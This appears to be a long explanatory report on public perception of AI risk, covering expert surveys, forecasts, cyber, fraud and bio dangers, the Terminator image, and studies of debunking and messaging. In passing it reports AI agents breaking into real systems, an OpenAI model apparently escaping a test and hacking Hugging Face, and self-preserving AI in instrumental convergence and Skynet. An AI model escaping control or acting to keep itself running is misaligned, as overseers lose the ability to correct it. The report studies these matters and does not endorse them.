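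The least worried experts also knew least about AI safety research. This doesn't show that they are wrong, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study the subject. In the paper's table, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different aims would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table. The sample was small and partly self-selected, as about 10% of the people invited took part.

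A much larger survey appears to support the sceptics. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports 3,718 answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, accounted for 3.4%, and keeping AI aligned and under control for another 4.0%. One respondent said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet, but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

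The survey question can't support Karanam's headline that AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. The 3.4% excludes anyone whose second-greatest worry is extinction. People can also worry most about a common harm while giving a catastrophe a substantial chance. In an earlier survey of thousands of researchers, which Field cites, roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The London survey is good evidence that researchers have many different worries, and that human misuse of AI is prominent among them. But it doesn't estimate what will happen, and it came before the incidents of 2026.

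### What forecasters expect by 2030

Saeri and colleagues did ask for probabilities. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could see one another's reasons and change their answers. Each expert rated the risks they knew about. The figures below are the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

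| Source of catastrophe | As usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophe" covered a wide range of events, including those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A very expensive computer failure could count without killing anyone. The categories also overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added together. For example, dangerous capabilities include an AI's ability to deceive or to design weapons, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident.

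Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, which in one case required about 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The gap comes partly from the definitions and partly from real disagreement. Individual views on an existential catastrophe range even more widely. According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. When experts disagree this much, an average is useful for comparing one danger with another but is a poor guide to the true odds.

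### Cyberattacks, disease and other dangers

Some other dangers are better supported by recorded incidents than loss of control is, and none of them requires an AI with its own goals.

| Danger | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Well grounded | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in real attacks |
| Biological misuse | Partly grounded | AI can supply expert knowledge, but no AI-assisted outbreak is publicly known |
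| Autonomous weapons | Well grounded | Such weapons exist, and armies have strong reasons to use them |
| Fraud | Well grounded | Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, though nobody has good totals |
| Mass persuasion | Partly grounded | AI changes opinions in experiments, but evidence of large effects outside them is limited |
| Concentration of power | Partly grounded | A few companies control the leading systems, but the later steps are mostly predictions |

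Cyberattack has the strongest technical evidence. AI can now help attackers find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and move through a victim's network. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute showed that advanced models could carry out complex attacks on simulated company networks, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

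Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first, and Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A hospital that can't afford to replace its old computers may not benefit much from a tool that finds a hundred faults in them. AI-assisted hacking already happens, though a national disaster caused by it is still a forecast.

The biological concern is that AI will help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. General-purpose systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise required, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

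However, a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and it is difficult to tell how much these requirements still hold people back. The most important step, turning advice into a working weapon, is therefore uncertain, and nobody can responsibly test the whole process. The possible death toll is still a good reason to take precautions. Some of these, such as better detection of new diseases and faster development of vaccines, would also help against natural outbreaks.

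People build autonomous weapons to attack, so the danger doesn't depend on speculation about a machine's goals. The record of their use is unclear because an observer on the ground can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021, a UN panel reported that armed drones that could attack without a link to an operator had been used against retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets. Saeri and colleagues put autonomous weapons in the same category as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their figure of 21.0% does not apply to autonomous weapons alone.

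Legal protections against autonomous weapons are weak. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block binding rules. Despite the General Assembly vote in October 2026, the Geneva conference a month later did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The ordinary laws of war still apply, although it may be hard to decide who is responsible when a weapon selects the wrong target.

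Fraud is the most ordinary danger on the list and among the best documented. Criminals use AI to imitate voices, write convincing messages and make fake sexual images for blackmail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and influence operations among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A company can report only the misuse it catches, so these cases prove that the problem exists but not how large it is. Fraud was the greatest worry about AI in only 0.9% of answers to the London survey, perhaps because each case seems minor compared with the end of the world.

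The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In experiments, AI-written material can change beliefs as effectively as material written by people. But the participants have agreed to read it, whereas voters can scroll past. Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of real-world AI manipulation but no sign, by the end of 2025, that it was widespread.

Concentration of power has a plausible mechanism, but it is slow and hard to observe. Rulers and employers have always needed other people to work for them, fight for them and at least put up with them. If AI could replace much of that work, strikes and refusals to cooperate would lose some of their force. The first step is visible, since few organisations can pay the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading system from scratch. The last step, in which those organisations or a government no longer need most people's cooperation,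 has not happened.

There may never be a single incident that proves power has begun to concentrate. The defences are familiar, such as competition law, elections and independent courts, and they work best before power has become concentrated. The experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues gave concentration of power an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with practical precautions in place, only one percentage point below weapons and cyberattacks.

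## Whether the robot picture helps or harms discussion of other dangers

There is much better evidence for the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and fraud than for those of robot soldiers, but hacking and fraud look nothing like *The Terminator*. People who warn about AI disagree over whether the film helps them. Some say the killer-robot picture uses up concern that should go to other dangers. Others say it makes every warning about AI sound silly. A few think it is useful because almost everyone knows a story in which AI goes badly wrong.

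All of these effects could occur at once in different people, so the size of each one matters. Researchers have mostly studied written warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Those warnings may not make readers think of robots, so the results apply only indirectly to the killer-robot picture.

### Charismatic threats

People care much more about saving the Siberian tiger than the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that possible causes of human extinction also differ in "charisma". They take the word from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers credit them with exceptional powers. Skynet is their main example of a charismatic threat. Climate change has little charisma because, to people in rich countries, it can seem to mean odd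 weather and bumpier flights.

Agar and Vilaça draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry". People have a limited capacity for concern, she argues, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. If she is right, a film that makes people worry about Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, makes them worry less about climate change. Agar and Vilaça think talk of the film also draws attention away from less exciting effects of AI, such as lost jobs and the environmental harm of powering it.

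A film can change how much people worry about a danger without telling them anything new about it. Agar and Vilaça call new evidence about a danger an intrinsic cause of worry, and they call anything else that changes how much people worry an extrinsic cause. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a fungus causes a pandemic that threatens to wipe out humanity. Good acting may make viewers more afraid of fungi, but it is not evidence that fungi are dangerous. A scientific paper showing that global warming was helping such fungi infect mice would provide that evidence.

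The distinction is useful, but it can't show that people worry too much about Skynet. An extrinsic cause may bring people's worry closer to the right level, and Agar and Vilaça accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done this for climate change. To decide whether a film has made people worry too much, they would need to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive. They write that they "offer no such analysis", yet they conclude that people tend to worry about the threat more than they should.

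One of Agar and Vilaça's reassurances has also become less convincing. They point out that language models learn from text on the internet, where nuclear launch codes are very unlikely to appear. But a program can break into a computer system without having read the password, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. By their own test, those incidents are an intrinsic reason to worry more.

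Climate change does not seem to be losing public attention to AI either. In Rethink Priorities' British survey on the causes of human extinction, people named climate change far more often than AI.

### Whether worry runs out

The argument also depends on worry being limited, so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others, and the evidence for that is weak. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it created a huge new worry within weeks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tracked people's concerns in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Elke Weber, who proposed the finite pool idea, was one of the researchers.

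An early poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that people whose worry about COVID-19 grew also tended to worry more about the climate and about terrorism, which has even less to do with a virus.

British evidence is similar. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. They rated climate change about as serious both times. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

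Even a war doesn't seem to make people worry less about other dangers. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. A single survey can't show that the war caused the extra worry, since anxious people may give high answers to both questions. Some earlier studies found that one worry displaced another, for example during the recession that began in 2008, so people's capacity for worry may be limited in some circumstances.

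Attention is more clearly limited than people's capacity to worry, because a front page has room for only a few stories. But a picture of a robot above an article about AI competes for attention far less than COVID-19, which filled the news for months and changed everyone's daily life.

### Doom headlines and present harms

Talk of extinction could still crowd out other concerns about AI by making biased software or faked videos seem trivial. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

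Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Everyone then rated possible results of AI. In the first experiment, the researchers asked whether AI was likely to cause each one or capable of causing it. This wording could mix up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so they later added separate questions about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of people who read nothing. A dash means the experiment did not include the question.

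| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made a catastrophe seem somewhat more possible. If anything, they also made people more likely to think that AI could cause present harms, although this was clear only in the first experiment. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so a few chance results were likely, and most of the other differences were no longer convincing after correcting for this.

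The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold after the correction, which is too close to ignore. But the third experiment was larger, and based on its results, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range excludes a fall of 0.42.

These are good experiments, and they make it hard to believe that reading about doom stops people caring about bias or lost jobs. However, they tested only brief exposure to headlines, and the headlines were not specifically about killer robots. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a minister dividing up a budget cannot give priority to everything. Hoes's own claim is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*,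 she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Newsrooms, legislatures and budgets

Distraction might affect editors, legislators and funders even if it does not affect the public, because they have to choose which dangers to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against simple distraction in individuals. It treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question.

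In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, complained that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that the most familiar stories distract the public. One remarked that a danger that is easy to talk about may not be the greatest risk. These are informed opinions, but the people who hold them were not measuring what editors or legislators did.

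In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues break down the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist. For each claim, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether this is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

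They find little support for the complaint. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

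One of the paper's authors works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. A few well-chosen laws also can't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They show that politicians kept dealing with those harms while people were talking about extinction, but politicians might have done more without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible in practice. To measure it, someone would have to follow the same newspapers, committees and funders for several years and check whether work on other harms fell after talk of extinction rose.

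### Embarrassment by association

Some people who worry about AI have a different complaint, that *The Terminator* makes them look ridiculous. In 2021, after a podcast played a clip from the second film, its guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, said that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk. She argued, in a reply skluug quotes, that people who think of robots coming to loathe humanity and shooting everyone will naturally find the whole subject absurd.

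Yudkowsky had said something similar to the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018. He thought people on every side of the argument were tired of journalists putting the Terminator's picture on every article, and he added that nobody sensible believes computer chips will spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda from 2020, lists the association with science fiction among the things that could stop people from dealing with the danger in time, because a subject that sounds like entertainment may get less serious thought than it needs.

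Piper and Yudkowsky have both spent years explaining AI risk to sceptical audiences, so they have probably met this reaction often. But they are more likely to remember someone who laughed than someone who lost interest for a duller reason, so it helps to ask the sceptics themselves.

### Why people rejected a warning about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their reactions. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, and a comment could count under more than one.

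| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only about ten people called the fear science fiction, and two said AI couldn't do it without a body. One of the ten wrote that the people behind the warning "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Far more people thought climate change, war or disease was more urgent. The statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war partly prompted this reply, and some of those people might have supported action on AI without the comparison.

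The researchers warn that some people may have given a reason they thought of afterwards. For example, someone could reject the statement because it reminded them of Skynet and then write that nuclear war matters more. The sorting of comments is also open to some doubt. One person who dismissed "catastrophic fairy tales" was counted among those who thought AI would stay under control, but the comment could equally have been counted as a complaint about fiction.

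Even if films were behind every comment that called the fear science fiction, said AI had no body, or said it lacked the feelings or intelligence to be dangerous, they would account for the views of at most 8.5% of the people who disagreed. Adding everyone who expected people to stay in control would bring the total to about 17%, less than half the share who thought other problems mattered more.

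In the survey, ordinary Americans read a sober sentence with no picture. Officials might fear ridicule more than these respondents did, and a picture of the Terminator's red-eyed skull above the sentence might have changed some answers. Researchers could test the picture's effect by giving people the same article with the Terminator's face, a photograph of a data centre, or no picture, and asking how serious the danger seemed.

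### The case for admitting the likeness

skluug thinks Piper should have given the podcast's host a different answer. In a 2022 essay, the writer argues that the fear behind *The Terminator* is essentially the real one: people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Listeners who mention the film have understood this much already. Telling them that they are wrong makes them feel stupid, and wastes a story that they know well.

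Rejecting the comparison with The Terminator can also be misleading. Skynet acts to protect itself, not out of hatred, so a speaker who complains about robots that hate us is objecting to something that isn't in the film. skluug suspects that speakers usually reject the comparison out of embarrassment, because people think the film is silly and speakers don't want AI risk to sound silly too. If they then describe machines that wipe out humanity, the audience may reasonably wonder whether they are hiding something.

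skluug gives an example of a denial that led a journalist astray. The news site Vox ran an article by Dylan Matthews saying that an AI disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. It described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he also meant control of resources, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the misunderstanding had produced the article's angle or the angle had produced the misunderstanding.

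The point about honesty is a good one, since a speaker who thinks that part of the story could happen should say so. The speaker can add that this part doesn't include the time travel or the robot soldiers. It is much less certain that this would persuade anyone. skluug claims no expertise and offers no test of the advice. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, which suggests that the familiar story is harder to use than skluug hopes.

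The comparison is also useful for only some dangers. It helps people begin to understand loss of control, and perhaps the risks of connecting AI to weapons. It does not help explain voice-cloning fraud or the concentration of power, and may lead listeners to expect that robots will be involved.

### Asteroid films and a real comet

skluug's main evidence that fiction can help is the history of defence against asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord tells it in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* made a splash with the public in 1998, at about the time that American scientists were getting support for a search for dangerous asteroids. Astronomers have since found nearly all of the largest ones.

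But Ord gives the films only part of the credit. In his account, scientists first went to Congress and won support from both parties. Then, in 1994, the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left a mark about the size of the Earth in the planet's clouds. The films came out four years later.

The official record supports that order. According to NASA, Congress first asked it to study the danger in 1991, which led to a report in 1992. After the comet hit Jupiter, the same House committee pressed the agency again. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* describes another real event from March 1998, when astronomers warned that an asteroid might pass within 40,000 kilometres of the Earth in 2028, and within a day revised the distance to 950,000 kilometres.

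*Deep Impact* opened on 8 May 1998. Thirteen days later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) records that participants discussed finding 90% of the objects more than a kilometre across within ten years. That summer, NASA set up a programme to do this, according to EarthSky. *Armageddon* can't have prompted the hearing because it didn't open until July.

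Judging by the timing, *Deep Impact* could have helped. A hearing on asteroids probably drew more reporters while the film was in cinemas, and politicians may have found the subject easier to explain to voters. But Congress had been interested for seven years by then, and the comet and the false alarm had both been in the news. The comet may even have encouraged studios to make the films. NASA may well have begun the same search at about the same time without either film.

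Asteroid research also faced ridicule, which began before these films. In The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on near-Earth objects, recalls a "giggle factor". Before the comet, people laughed at the danger because nobody had seen such a collision. Even after both films had been hits, Time reported that "legions of nonbelievers remain". In 2019 NASA's head, Jim Bridenstine, was still telling a conference that "this is not about Hollywood", according to Slashdot's *Expect a Major Asteroid Strike in Your Lifetime, Says NASA Head*.

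Public interest also did not guarantee money. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) describes a hearing nine years after the films at which a NASA official said the agency could not do more to detect asteroids with the resources it had. Members of Congress were complaining about the threatened closure of a giant radio telescope in Puerto Rico that was important for the work.

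When his interviewers asked whether people could repeat the success with other dangers, Ord was "not that optimistic". He thought the asteroid researchers had been a bit lucky with the comet and the films. They also had an easier case to make. One interviewer observed that nobody can seriously dispute what happens when a large rock hits the Earth, and that one country could afford the search. Experts still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and no instrument can count dangerous AI systems in advance the way telescopes can count asteroids.

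*The Terminator* had been famous for 38 years when skluug complained in the essay that AI risk was still among the most neglected problems. This is some evidence against the view that a well-known film creates political momentum. Wider concern followed the release of ChatGPT, a real system that people could try. Ord had expected something like this, and said in his interview that signs of the technology's power and near misses would probably alert people to the danger.

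*WarGames* fits the same pattern, because President Reagan's officials found that the weakness shown in the film was real. A story seems to help most when the people it interests can then find real evidence.

### Which claim has the best support

The best-supported claim is that the robot picture discredits real concerns, but the evidence supports only a modest version of it. Some people say in their own words that the danger is science fiction, but they were about 3% of those who rejected the extinction statement. Among the American public, films are therefore a minor obstacle compared with the belief that other problems are more urgent. The effect on scientists and officials could be larger, because they have reputations to protect, but these studies didn't measure it.

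The evidence for the other two claims is weaker. Hoes and Gilardi tested directly whether people became less concerned about present harms and found no consistent sign that they did, though those harms could still be crowded out in newsrooms and legislatures. The asteroid films may have helped a campaign that was already succeeding, but a real comet also helped, and because neither film featured a robot army, they are weak evidence about the effect of that image.

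## How to move attention to better-supported risks

Films seem to be a minor obstacle to public concern about AI, so removing the image of killer robots would not by itself make people think about hacking, fraud or loss of control. Communicators have tried to shift attention more directly by correcting false beliefs, presenting other dangers first, or changing their words, pictures and stories. Researchers have tested some of these methods thoroughly, though mostly on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, while other methods have little more than good arguments to support them.

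Worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about others, so a communicator can draw attention to one danger without first talking people out of their worry about another.

### Correcting a false belief

People can correct the beliefs that come with a picture of a robot, such as the belief that a dangerous AI would need a body. They can't correct the picture directly, because it isn't true or false.

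*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues) recommends stating the fact, mentioning the myth once, explaining how it misleads, and then repeating the fact. A correction about robots might read: "AI can do serious damage through the computers people connect it to. Films suggest that a dangerous AI needs a body, but they show robots because a program is hard to film. In 2026, AI agents without bodies broke into real companies' systems."

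The most important part of a correction is explaining how software could hurt people. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025), people often prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Someone who hears only "it won't be robots" still lacks that explanation and may go back to imagining robots. Even after a good correction, the old belief can still affect behavior. Someone who thought a restaurant had poisoned a relative may accept that it didn't and still avoid eating there.

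Communicators used to worry that repeating a myth to deny it would make people believe it more. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) describes a rerun of a small study that had found such a backfire. The researchers tested 380 British adults immediately after the correction and again a week later. One group read ten vaccine myths beside the matching facts, and another read only the myths, each labelled as a myth. Neither group came to believe the myths more. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, a backfire appeared in one experiment but not in the next. A speaker can therefore mention *The Terminator* without much fear of reinforcing its picture of AI risk.

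Experts who keep denying that killer robots are coming may also create a smaller problem, by leading audiences to think that other people expect them. In *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false claims about the 2024 Olympics. Fact-checks did not make people believe the false claims, but made them slightly more likely to think that others would, an effect of about an eighth of a standard deviation. This effect may not carry over to claims about killer robots.

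The format of a correction matters less than advocates of particular formats once thought. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which giving a correction mattered much more than how it was arranged. In the first, 588 Americans read corrections about climate change. Their average scores for accurate beliefs, on a five-point scale, were 3.64 when the fact came first, 3.54 when the myth came first and 3.50 when the myth was left out. One question showed a clear difference. When asked what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming, people who read the myth first gave an average estimate of 77%, while those who read the fact first gave 89%. The correct figure was 97%.

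Lewandowsky and colleagues advise leaving a myth alone if it isn't spreading or doing harm. Few people mention killer robots when they describe their fears about AI, so a speaker who opens with "Forget the Terminator" is probably correcting a belief that most of the audience doesn't hold.

Corrections can also make people doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. A campaign against "science-fiction fears" could similarly make people doubt dangers that evidence supports.

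### How long a correction lasts

The effect of a single correction fades quickly. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes an experiment in which a correction had a very large effect on people's reliance on a false claim straight afterwards (a partial eta squared of 0.49) and a much smaller one after a delay (0.07). This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the correction accounts for, leaving aside the other factors the researchers varied. Hoes and colleagues questioned their American participants again after a week and found that all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared.

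More encouragingly, Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023) found in *Combatting rumors around the French election* that fact-checking articles still reduced belief in false rumours a week later, although readers had forgotten many of the details. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, a study of the World Health Organization's COVID-19 graphics, the benefit of one correction was short-lived if people then saw the false claim again. A second correction added no further benefit but preserved that of the first. Most people will see another robot film, so a single lesson on what AI can do is unlikely to be enough.

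Confirming a true statement may work better than denying a false one. In the Olympic study, fact-checks that confirmed true claims improved people's judgements by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted. Repeating that criminals use AI to imitate voices might do more good than repeating that robots won't hunt anyone, although nobody has compared the two.

### Everyday harms or extinction

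*Bypassing misinformation without confrontation improves policy support as much as correcting it* (Calabrese and Albarracín, 2023) reports three experiments in which people received false information against genetically modified food. Telling them about the food's benefits reduced their opposition as much as correcting the false claims did. For AI, the same approach would mean talking about better-supported risks instead of the robots.

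In October 2025 Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They report the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 people to compare them. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. An average participant therefore saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

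Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, so three messages may be too few to judge a theme.

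The test is good evidence about which of these messages people prefer, but weaker evidence about what they would do. Nobody had to sign anything, and in focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the problem with political action. The ranking is also relative, so the least popular of the 18 messages might still move people who would otherwise have heard nothing.

The researchers had an interest in the results. Two worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They publish their method and its limits, and a campaigner has good reason to want an accurate test. But the researchers were looking for messages that mobilise people, and a message can do that without describing a better-supported danger. The six themes did not include cyberattacks or fraud,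 two of the best-documented dangers.

The paper also recommends vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be", to take advantage of the availability heuristic. This may well be effective, but it relies on people judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Critics accuse *The Terminator* of encouraging the same mistake with a less realistic subject.

### Using a real incident

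A real event may shift people's attention when a warning does not. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal Americans. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script told how an OpenAI model had escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

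They also began to mention films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The new script had acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which probably encouraged this. The comparison does not seem to have stopped people from taking the incident seriously, which is weak evidence against the advice to avoid mentioning *The Terminator* at all costs.

Focus groups can't show how large the effect would be in the whole population. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising. The incident may explain most of the effect, but testing that would require an experiment that changes only the incident.

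A persuasive presentation can also move people without making them better informed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and was the speaker. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose a full band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, even though 61% of people did not change their answer.

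Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him. The survey shows that an evening of argument can change people's minds, but it doesn't show whether their new estimates were more accurate.

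### Changing the words

Critics often object to language that makes AI sound human, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". It seems obvious that such words would encourage people to imagine a machine with a will of its own. Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

The researchers took published articles about two kinds of AI, the language models behind chatbots and the systems that recommend films or products, and made two versions of each. In one passage, the first version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". People read seven or eight pages in one style and answered questions before and after. After removing those who did badly on a reading test, the researchers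 had 815 participants, including 97 who read a separate set of articles about the dangers of AI.

The human-sounding words made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two kinds of AI, the evidence favoured the conclusion that the styles had similar effects on 12 of 13 measures, and was unclear on the other. The measures covered losing control of AI, replacing human workers and who is to blame when AI does harm.

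The articles about danger led readers to think AI was worse for society. Readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but this result is less certain, because the questions about testing were different the second time and the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The result on losing control was inconclusive.

What a text says about AI therefore seems to matter more than whether its verbs sound human. This result comes from a single 38-minute reading session, and years of hearing that chatbots "want" things might have an effect that one session did not. There are still good reasons to choose accurate verbs, but an editor with limited time would do better to check whether the article explains the danger correctly.

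### Changing the pictures

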